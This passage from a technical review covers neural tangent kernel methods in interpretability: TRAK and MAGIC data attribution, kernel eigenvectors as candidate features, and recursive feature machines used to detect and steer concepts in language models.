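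Engel and colleagues say that nothing guarantees that the surrogate "reasons" as the network does, and their own experiments give reason to doubt that it does. They trained small networks to tell handwritten 7s from 1s and built kernel machines from the networks' tangent kernels. When they altered the images slightly to cause mistakes, the kernel machines were much easier to fool than the networks, so the match on ordinary images didn't extend to altered ones.

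They didn't test whether the explanations help people. Their agreement scores also don't measure how the network would change if someone deleted the examples with the largest shares, since measuring that requires retraining the network without them.

### Predicting what different data would do

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) designed TRAK around retraining. The name stands for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, where the "after kernel" is the empirical NTK after training. Simon and colleagues count data-attribution methods among the practical tools that deep learning theory has already helped produce. TRAK works in five steps.

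1. Replace the trained network with its straight-line approximation around the final weights. The approximation is a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, whose inputs are the network's gradients.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it from millions of numbers to a few thousand.
3. Apply a known formula for how a logistic regression changes when one training example is removed. This gives every training example a score.
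4. Repeat the process with several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

For one network, the scores in step 3 are

$$\tau(z)=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is the compressed gradient for the test example $z$, and $\Phi$ stacks the compressed gradients of the training examples. (This $\tau$ is a list of scores, unrelated to Kendall's.) Apart from the compression, the terms before $Q$ are the same row of multipliers, $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}$, that the fixed-kernel formula applies to the labels. TRAK applies them to $Q$, which contains $1-p_i$ for each training example, where $p_i$ is the network's probability for the correct class. An example therefore counts for less when the network gives its correct class a higher probability,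 with a weight of 0.4 at $p_i=0.6$ and 0.01 at $p_i=0.99$.

To test an attribution method, Park and colleagues added up its scores for the examples in a subset of the training data and used the sum to predict a network's output after training on that subset. They drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five networks on each. For each of 2,000 test examples, they ranked the halves by the networks' average output and by the predicted output, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The average of these correlations is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). An LDS of 1 means the rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are uncorrelated on average.

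The table compares TRAK with three other methods. Datamodels fit the scores directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained networks. TracIn adds up gradient similarities at checkpoints saved during training. Influence functions use the curvature of the error to estimate the effect of giving one example slightly more weight. QNLI is a language task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. The numbers in brackets show how many networks each method used.

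| Task | TRAK | Datamodels | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.344 (20,000) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.145 (30,000) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) |

On CIFAR-10, TRAK took 20 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 2,500 minutes for datamodels. Datamodels can outperform TRAK if they use even more networks.

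TRAK's scores are much higher than those of the other methods that need little compute, but they are still low. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in the ranking. With 100 networks, TRAK reached 0.41 on CIFAR-10, or about 17 per cent. Some of the shortfall is noise, because an average over five networks still depends on their random starting weights.

### Where TRAK's accuracy comes from

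TRAK depends heavily on averaging across networks. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, its linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.096 with one network and about 0.5 with a hundred. Park and colleagues average on purpose, because the training data can't explain differences due to random starting weights. Averaging suits someone who wants to know how a dataset shapes networks in general, but a hospital that runs one network may care about the differences it removes.

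The order of averaging matters too. Averaging the networks' kernels first and calculating one set of scores from the result lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.120. A single average kernel is therefore a poor substitute for a collection of networks with different kernels. This problem disappears in the NTK limit, because all the networks share one kernel.

Dropping the inverse matrix from the formula reduced the LDS even more, from 0.499 to 0.056. Without the inverse, the scores mainly measure how similar two gradients are. But the effect of removing an example also depends on how well the remaining examples can make up for its absence, as in the earlier calculation with two training examples. Using only the last layer's gradients reduced the LDS from 0.516 to 0.198, which means that much of the useful information is in the gradients of earlier layers.

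*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the sources of TRAK's error mathematically. The formula for removing one example adds almost no error. The linear approximation adds a lot, but it still separates very influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too far can destroy that distinction. The formal results apply only to models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many of the networks people use.

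### Deleting the examples that TRAK finds

A method with a modest LDS can still find influential examples. Park and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they deleted the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5 per cent of the data, and retrained the model. CLIP's similarity score for the pair fell by an average of 0.36. Deleting the 400 examples most similar to the pair by CLIP's own scores reduced it by only 0.11, and deleting those chosen by TracIn had no significant effect.

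They also looked at 50 facts that a language model had learned during fine-tuning. The dataset labelled the training passages that stated each fact. TRAK was worse at finding these passages than BM25, a standard search method based on matching words. But deleting the passages TRAK picked and fine-tuning the model again reduced accuracy on the facts by 34 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for BM25's passages and 12 per cent for the passages that stated the facts.

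One possible reason is that the model learns language patterns. A sentence saying that someone from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it infer that someone from Korea is Korean. Another is that it combines facts from different passages. In either case, a passage that supports the model's answer may have had little influence on it. A user needs a search engine to check the answer and an attribution method to find out where it came from.

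These results also complicate the warning against showing only the top few examples. TRAK's last step assumes that most training examples hardly matter to a given prediction, whereas Engel and colleagues found contributions spread across the whole dataset. Both findings can hold, because Engel and colleagues divided up a surrogate's score, while Park and colleagues deleted data and retrained. Deleting a small group of examples can have a large effect even if the group's share of the kernel sum is small.

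### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

Domingos's claim that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine seems to avoid the problem of a changing kernel. It starts from the training equation, which holds at any width. Adding up all the changes in the output over a training run of length $T$ gives

$$f(x)=f_0(x)-\sum_j\int_0^T K_t(x,x_j)\left(f_t(x_j)-y_j\right)dt$$

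where $K_t$ is the empirical NTK at time $t$. This is exact for squared loss and very small steps. It expresses the prediction as the starting output plus one contribution from each training example. Domingos adds up the kernel over the whole run to get what he calls the path kernel, and treats the errors as the source of the coefficients. Engel and colleagues regard the equivalence as well established.

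However, the coefficients here depend on the new input, whereas an ordinary kernel machine uses the same coefficient for a training example whatever the input. Suppose training has two halves, each lasting one unit of time, and a training example has an error of 1 in the first half and 0.2 in the second. Input A has a kernel score of 1 with the example in the first half and 0 in the second, and input B has the reverse. Both inputs have a path kernel of 1 with the example, but the example changes the output for A by 1 and the output for B by only 0.2, so no single coefficient works for both.

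The path kernel also depends on the labels, the starting weights and everything that happened during training. We can calculate it only after training the network, so unlike the infinite-width kernel, it can't predict the result in advance. If we remove an example, the path changes and we need a new kernel. The formula correctly records how the training examples moved the output. But this doesn't support Domingos's stronger claim that it makes the weights much easier to interpret, because the kernel is still computed from millions of uninterpreted gradients.

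A record of how much each training example contributed to a prediction also doesn't reliably predict what would happen if we removed an example. TracIn approximates this record using a few checkpoints, and its LDS on CIFAR-10 was only 0.056. The small number of checkpoints may be part of the reason, but even a complete record would overstate the effect of deleting one of two nearly identical examples. If each supplied half of a change and we delete one, the other has a larger error for longer and supplies most of the missing half.

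### Following the change through training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) takes this interaction into account. It calculates how the final output would change if each training example counted slightly less at every step where it appeared. This requires differentiating through the whole of training, but not a fixed kernel. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1 per cent of the data, the method's predictions had an LDS of nearly 1, while the methods they compared it with often stayed below 0.4. Its predictions were less accurate when they removed 20 per cent, because the output doesn't respond linearly to larger changes.

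An LDS of 1 here isn't directly comparable with TRAK's 0.27. Park and colleagues removed half the data and averaged over random starts, whereas MAGIC predicts the result of one run with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples. MAGIC therefore suits the hospital's question about a single network better. But as *MathaMAGICal* (2026) points out, MAGIC's scores describe only that run, and scores from a different random start could rank the same data differently. The method also needs a training recipe in which small changes to the data have smooth effects.

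The results seem to be reproducible. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, reports scores for MAGIC on a fine-tuned GPT-2 that are comparable to the original scores, based on 400 retraining runs. TRAK is still used for comparison. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) includes it in tests on images and text, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests several variants on language models. But the best predictions for a single run now come from following the actual course of training, without the approximation that makes the tangent kernel simple.

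### When fine-tuning is close to linear

The approximation should work better when the weights need to move only a short distance. This can be true of fine-tuning a language model, because the model has already learned a great deal and the new task may have only a few dozen examples. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* why a model with 100 million or more parameters doesn't overfit so little data. They extended the NTK theory to Adam, a widely used optimiser, and tested it on 14 language tasks.

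Malladi and colleagues found that prompting often made fine-tuning behave like training with a fixed kernel. Prompting turns a task into the word prediction that the model was already trained to do. To classify film reviews, for example, one could add "It was ___" to each review and compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". The prompt may help because a new output layer with random weights would give the model more to learn.

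They also used the kernel to suggest why fine-tuning can succeed when it changes the weights in only a few directions. According to Park and colleagues, the argument relies on random projections, as TRAK does. If projecting the gradients onto a few thousand random directions roughly preserves their inner products, it also roughly preserves the kernel, and training follows nearly the same course. Park and colleagues cite the NTK's success on language tasks as a reason to expect TRAK to work on larger models.

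The fine-tuning result is a tendency, so a fixed kernel may not describe every fine-tuning run. Longer runs, larger datasets and tasks very different from the original training would move the weights further.

For a single small step we don't need a fixed kernel at all. Ren and Sutherland use this in their 2025 account of how learning one answer shifts the probability of others. Suppose a model gives three possible answers to a question probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and we train it towards the third. To a first approximation, the scores behind these probabilities change by

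$$\eta K(x,x')\times(-0.6,\,-0.3,\,+0.9)$$

where $x'$ is the question we train on, $x$ is the question whose answers we are watching, and $\eta$ is the step size. (This assumes that the kernel treats all three answers alike and separately.) If $\eta K=0.5$ and the two questions are the same, the probabilities become 0.52, 0.30 and 0.18. For another question, the kernel determines how much of the change carries over.

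Training a model away from one answer can make another answer less likely too. If we push the third answer down by the same amount, the signs reverse and the probabilities become 0.66, 0.29 and 0.05. The second answer becomes slightly less likely because the answer that was already most likely gains the most.

These calculations explain changes from a pretrained model, and they take that model's kernel as given. Park and colleagues' experiment with facts had the same limit. They used only facts that the language model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, so the examples responsible had to be in the fine-tuning data. For a fact the model already knew, those examples would be in its pretraining data instead.

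## Does the tangent kernel reveal the features inside a trained network?

The tangent kernel reveals some of the features inside small networks that researchers already understand. In a small language model, the kernel's leading eigenvectors also match grammatical categories slightly better than a standard analysis of the activations does. But there seems to be no published test of whether networks use the features these eigenvectors pick out, so for now these features are only candidates.

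### An eigenvector as a candidate feature

For $N$ inputs and a single output, the empirical NTK is an $N\times N$ table of similarity scores, and each of its eigenvectors assigns one number to every input. A feature such as redness does the same, with high values for red things and low values for others. Lin (2025) proposes in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues may track the features a network has learned. This is appealing partly because an eigenvector has an exact definition, whereas mechanistic interpretability, as Kunin and colleagues point out, lacks a theoretical framework for defining features.

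Take the imaginary model of eggs and cubes again, and suppose its kernel gives each picture a score of 1 with itself, 0.6 with a picture of the same colour, 0.2 with one of the same shape and 0 with one that differs in both. The eigenvectors are then:

| Pattern | Blue egg | Blue cube | Red egg | Red cube | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Colour | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.4 |
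| Shape | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Colour and shape combined | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The second and third eigenvectors are readable features. But if the scores for the same colour and the same shape were both 0.4, colour and shape would have equal eigenvalues. Any mixture of the two would then also be an eigenvector, and a computer could easily return an unreadable mixture. Lin therefore often compares a whole group of eigenvectors with a whole group of features.

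To see why large eigenvalues might matter, let $J$ be the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, with one row per input. The kernel is $K=JJ^\top$. If we move the weights a small distance along $J^\top v$, where $v$ is an eigenvector of $K$, the outputs change in proportion to $JJ^\top v=\lambda v$. So when the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is large, a small, coordinated change in the weights can strongly raise or lower the outputs in the pattern $v$. A network plausibly responds this way to patterns it already represents, but no theorem guarantees it. Lin calls the idea a conjecture, since none of the networks in the experiments is in the fixed-kernel regime.

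The Jacobian is usually too big to store. With 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million weights, it has ten trillion entries, which would take up 40,000 gigabytes. But we can multiply a vector $v$ by $K$ without storing $K$ or the Jacobian. A backward pass through the network gives $J^\top v$, and a second calculation gives the change in the outputs when the weights move in that direction. Lanczos iteration repeats this multiplication, starting from a random vector and removing from each new vector whatever overlaps with the earlier ones. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues soon dominate. Lin uses twice as many multiplications as the number of eigenvectors wanted, so 25 eigenvectors take 50.

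### Features that adversarial images exploit

Researchers had looked at kernel eigenvectors before, in studies of adversarial examples. These are images with changes so small that people barely notice them, but which make an accurate classifier give the wrong answer. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split the infinite-width prediction into one part for each eigenvector $v_i$ of the training kernel:

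$$f^{(i)}(x)=\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,K(x,X)\,v_i\,(v_i^\top\mathbf y)$$

The parts add up to the full prediction. For two classes, $v_i^\top\mathbf y$ is a single number, so the labels determine only the sign and size of each part. Tsilivis and Kempe call a part useful if its sign predicts the label better than always guessing the more common class, and robust if it still predicts well after someone slightly alters the image to cause a wrong prediction.

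They calculated these parts for several kernels, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes, and visualised each part through its gradient with respect to the pixels. The leading parts looked similar across architectures. The fourth seemed to represent an image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. The parts with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many of the parts with smaller eigenvalues were useful but not robust, and looked like random noise.

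This suggests why a network might become easier to fool as training continues. It learns the robust patterns first because they have the largest eigenvalues, then improves its accuracy with fragile ones. But Tsilivis and Kempe couldn't build a good robust classifier by keeping only the robust patterns.

Tsilivis and Kempe also used the kernel to calculate adversarial images without training a network. These images fooled wide two-layer networks about as well as images designed with full access to the networks' weights. So the kernel describes these networks' weaknesses, but they deliberately trained the networks close to the fixed-kernel regime. The interpretations of the features also rest on judgment by eye and cover only a handful of the thousands of eigenvectors.

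For ordinary networks, they tracked the empirical NTK of a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, changed the kernel's shape more than normal training did, but the kernel stabilized after a few epochs. Adversarial training also concentrated more of the kernel's weight in its top 20 eigenvalues, which would fit a greater reliance on robust features. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) objects that earlier studies concentrated on the early stage of adversarial training, and follows the kernel through the rest of training.

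In 2022, Loo and colleagues also visualised kernel eigenvectors in small image models to study adversarial training. None of this work had an independent list of the features the networks contained.

### Modular addition, where the features are known

Lin therefore turned to modular addition, where researchers know that trained networks use Fourier features. Lin first tested a network like Gromov's, with 512 hidden neurons, trained on 70 per cent of the input pairs for $P=29$.

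After training, the kernel's leading eigenvectors came in two blocks of 56, each followed by a sharp drop in the eigenvalues. There are 14 distinct frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, so the waves in $a$ form a family of 28. The waves in $b$, in $a+b$ and in $a-b$ also form families of 28, so each block is the right size for two families.

To check the match, Lin added up the squared inner products between a block's eigenvectors and a family's waves. A total of 28 would mean that the block contains the entire family. The total was 27.54 for the first block with the waves in $a$, and 26.53 for the second block with the waves in $a+b$. For random vectors it was about 1.8, close to what chance predicts for 56 directions in an 841-dimensional space (one dimension per pair). Networks trained with $P=19$, 23 and 31 also had two blocks of the corresponding sizes.

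The first block is already there before training, which makes it less impressive. The network receives each pair as a list of zeros with a 1 in the position for $a$ and another in the position for $b$. The part of the kernel from the hidden layer's incoming weights contains the inner product of two such lists, which is 1 for $(3,5)$ and $(3,8)$, since they share a number, and 0 for $(3,5)$ and $(4,8)$, which share none. Random starting weights make the numbers nearly interchangeable, so the shift symmetry that Rubin and colleagues used makes the eigenvectors approximately Fourier waves, whatever the labels. Lin sees this as an opportunity, since someone might have predicted before training that the network would use Fourier features.

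The second block does reflect learning. Its overlap with the waves in $a+b$ was small at first and rose smoothly during training, fastest at about the time grokking began. But the block also contains the waves in $a-b$, which the hidden layer computes but which mostly cancel in the network's output. The kernel includes them because the gradient for an outgoing weight is the neuron's activation, whether or not that activation's contribution cancels in the output. A large eigenvalue can therefore show that a layer computes a pattern without showing that the pattern affects the answer.

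### Known frequencies in a transformer

The transformer is a harder case because it uses only a few frequencies, which differ from one training run to the next. Lin trained a one-layer transformer, again with $P=29$, that ended up using two frequencies. Since the kernels of its layers differed in size by orders of magnitude, Lin calculated a separate kernel for each weight matrix.

A family with one sine and one cosine for each of these two frequencies has four members. The leading eigenvectors had overlaps of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4 with the matching families, compared with at most 0.16 for random vectors. Four more training runs gave weaker matches. The table shows the lowest and highest overlaps across the weight matrices, as a share of the maximum.

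| Frequencies used | Test accuracy | Lowest overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 68% | 99% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 54% | 92% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 38% | 78% |
| 4 | 67.0% | 43% | 68% |

Lin concludes that the pattern is robust across runs. All of these overlaps are well above those for random vectors, which never exceed about 4 per cent, but some leave out more than half of a family. The matches are generally better in networks that solve the task well, as we'd expect if the eigenvectors track the finished algorithm.

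Several of the best scores don't depend on the tangent kernel in any important way. For the last weight matrix, which turns the final activations into a score for each answer, the kernel is the inner product of those activations. For the output matrix of the transformer's hidden layer, it is the inner product of the hidden activations, multiplied by a constant for each answer. Four of the six overlaps in Lin's main run come from these two matrices. Principal component analysis (PCA) on the activations alone, without first subtracting the average, would give the same eigenvectors.

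### Grammar in a small language model

Lin's third experiment used Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 18 layers and 270 million parameters. The inputs were 1,024 passages of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Lin chose passages in which the model's predicted next word and the real one were the same part of speech, such as a noun or a verb. A separate program labelled each predicted word's part of speech and other properties, such as whether it was plural or in the past tense.

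Gemma has 262,144 possible output tokens, so a kernel over all its outputs would be enormous. The scores for these tokens come from only 640 final activations, so Lin calculated the eigenvectors from gradients of those activations instead. Each eigenvector still had 640 numbers for each passage, which Lin reduced to a single score along the direction that captured most of the pattern.

Each layer had 25 eigenvectors, for 450 in all. For each grammatical property, Lin used half of the passages to pick the eigenvector that matched it best, then tested that eigenvector on the other half. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random passage with the property gets a higher score than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For comparison, Lin did the same with the top 25 principal components of the activations at each layer.

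| Property of the predicted word | Best eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Adverb | 0.838 | 0.789 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eigenvectors had a small but fairly consistent advantage. They did better on 13 of the 14 properties, and their average advantage over all 14 was about 0.03. With three new selections of passages, they did better on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13.

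Lin could interpret some eigenvectors without labels. The 20 passages that scored highest on one layer-16 eigenvector all stopped just before a verb in its base form, as in "The friendly bear decided to". For another, nearly all of the top 20 stopped before a noun. But Lin chose these as especially clear examples, so we can't infer from them how many of the 450 are interpretable. Lin needed the labels to find the best eigenvector for a given property.

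A fairer comparison would also use those labels in the baseline. PCA ignores them until the final selection, whereas a simple classifier trained on the activations could use them from the start. Lin chose PCA partly because it works with little data. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into many rarely active features, would probably need far more than 65,000 tokens, but a simple classifier wouldn't.

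The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the gradients, because the two methods used different activations. Lin's kernel combines the activations inside a layer's feedforward part with information about how later layers affect the output, while the PCA used the activations leaving the layer. Running PCA on the same internal activations would isolate the gradients' contribution.

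These features may be unusually easy for this method to find because they describe the word the model is about to predict, and the kernel is computed from gradients of the model's outputs. A property of the story that affects the output only indirectly, such as which character is lying, would be a harder test.

Lin acknowledges that the results show only correlation. To test whether the model uses these features, an experiment could remove the corresponding direction from the hidden activations and check whether the model stops predicting nouns where it should predict them, while its other predictions stay about the same. Moving the weights along $J^\top v$ and checking whether the outputs change in the pattern $v$ would not test this, because a small enough step always changes them in proportion to $\lambda v$. Neither the activation test nor an independent replication seems to have appeared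 by October 2026.

### Letting a kernel machine learn features

Another line of work changes the kernel machine so that its features depend on the labels. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced the recursive feature machine (RFM), which alternates between making predictions and adjusting its measure of similarity. A common version uses the kernel

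$$K_M(x,x')=\exp\left(-\tfrac1L\sqrt{(x-x')^\top M\,(x-x')}\right)$$

where $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance and $M$ determines how much each direction of the input counts. At the start, all directions count equally. The machine fits the training labels with this kernel, then calculates how its fitted function $f$ would change if each training input moved slightly. The next $M$ is the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

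$$M=\frac1n\sum_i\nabla_x f(x_i)\,\nabla_x f(x_i)^\top$$

Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the gradients at two training examples are $(2,0.2)$ and $(2,-0.2)$. Their average outer product is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 0.04. In the next round, a difference of 1 in the first coordinate counts as a distance of $\sqrt4=2$, and the same difference in the second counts as $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$, whereas both counted as 1 before. The machine's measure of similarity now gives more weight to the first coordinate, which matters more for predicting these labels.

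$M$ uses gradients with respect to the inputs, so its eigenvectors are directions in the input space. The tangent kernel uses gradients with respect to the weights, and its eigenvectors are patterns across a dataset.

*Mechanism of feature learning* argues that neural networks learn features in a similar way. For each layer, it compares the AGOP with a matrix, computed from the layer's weights, that shows which input directions the layer emphasises. The two were nearly proportional in trained networks, and they matched better where researchers expect feature learning, such as in finite-width networks with starting weights near zero. This correlation doesn't prove that gradient descent follows the RFM's two steps.

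The mathematical results concern a simpler, linear version of the Recursive Feature Machine. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024), in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, prove that this version can recover a matrix that depends on only a few directions. It also beat deep linear networks at filling in a matrix's missing entries. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) studies the same version with noisy data.

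RFMs show that kernel methods can learn features, but they don't rely on taking a network to infinite width. The kernel above isn't a tangent kernel, and its formula doesn't involve a network.

### Finding concepts in a language model

For interpretability, RFMs are mainly used with a language model's activations as inputs. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) gave a model labelled prompts, recorded its activations and trained an RFM at each layer to recognise a concept. The top eigenvector of each RFM's $M$ gives a direction for that concept in the layer's activations. As few as 64 labelled prompts could be enough. Science published a paper on this research in February 2026, according to MIT News.

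The RFM detected concepts only slightly better than simpler methods did. The table gives each method's accuracy on four tests related to hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). Every method used activations from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and combined information from all its layers.

| Test | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 93.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
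| HaluEval, general | 83.7% | 84.0% | 81.8% |
| FAVA | 68.4% | 66.1% | 61.4% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 64.5% | 63.7% | 66.7% |

On the last two tests, accuracy varied by four points or more between random splits of the data, so most of these differences could be chance. GPT-4o, asked to judge the answers directly, reached 65.2 per cent on the first test. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o therefore comes from reading the activations, and linear methods do this nearly as well. However, *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that RFM directions were reliable detectors across 11 tasks, unlike the directions from ReFT, a fine-tuning method inspired by interpretability.

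Unlike Lin, Beaglehole and colleagues also intervened on the models. They added a concept's direction to the activations at each layer, a technique called steering. Steering could make a model translate a Python program into JavaScript when it had been asked to repeat the program. GPT-4o rated the translations made with the RFM's directions best overall, while PCA's directions produced no valid programs. The researchers ran 15 of the translations with top marks, and 14 worked. All the methods did about equally well at translating between human languages.

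In another example, they asked what "Newton" is known for while steering the model towards Cam Newton, the American football player. With the RFM direction, the model described his football career. With the direction from linear regression, the model still talked about the laws of motion and added that Newton had invented the first baseball. The RFM seems to have found a more specific direction here, but the example covers only one name and the comparisons were hand-picked.

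Steering shows that later layers respond predictably to a direction, but not that the model normally represents the concept by moving along it. Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that the same vector works for both detection and steering. English and Chinese are easy to tell apart because their characters differ, but it isn't obvious why steering along the direction that separates them should also translate one into the other.

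Failed steering is even harder to interpret. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested RFM directions for 512 concepts on the same Llama model. They varied only which of four formatting tokens at the end of the prompt supplied the activations. With one token, they steered the model towards 74.5 per cent of the fears they tested, such as a fear of marriage, but with another, only 10.3 per cent. For moods, the second token worked better, at 99.0 per cent against 72.5 per cent for the first.

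The earlier method always used the second token and succeeded with 49.3 per cent of the concepts. When Davarmanesh and colleagues chose, at each layer, the token that paid most attention to the words introducing the concept, success rose to 78.2 per cent. Further changes, including training the RFM on how strongly each prompt evoked the concept, raised it to about 95 per cent. The model therefore contained hundreds of concepts that had seemed absent. The choice of token affected the simpler linear methods similarly. Davarmanesh and colleagues say it is still unclear why training produces these directions.
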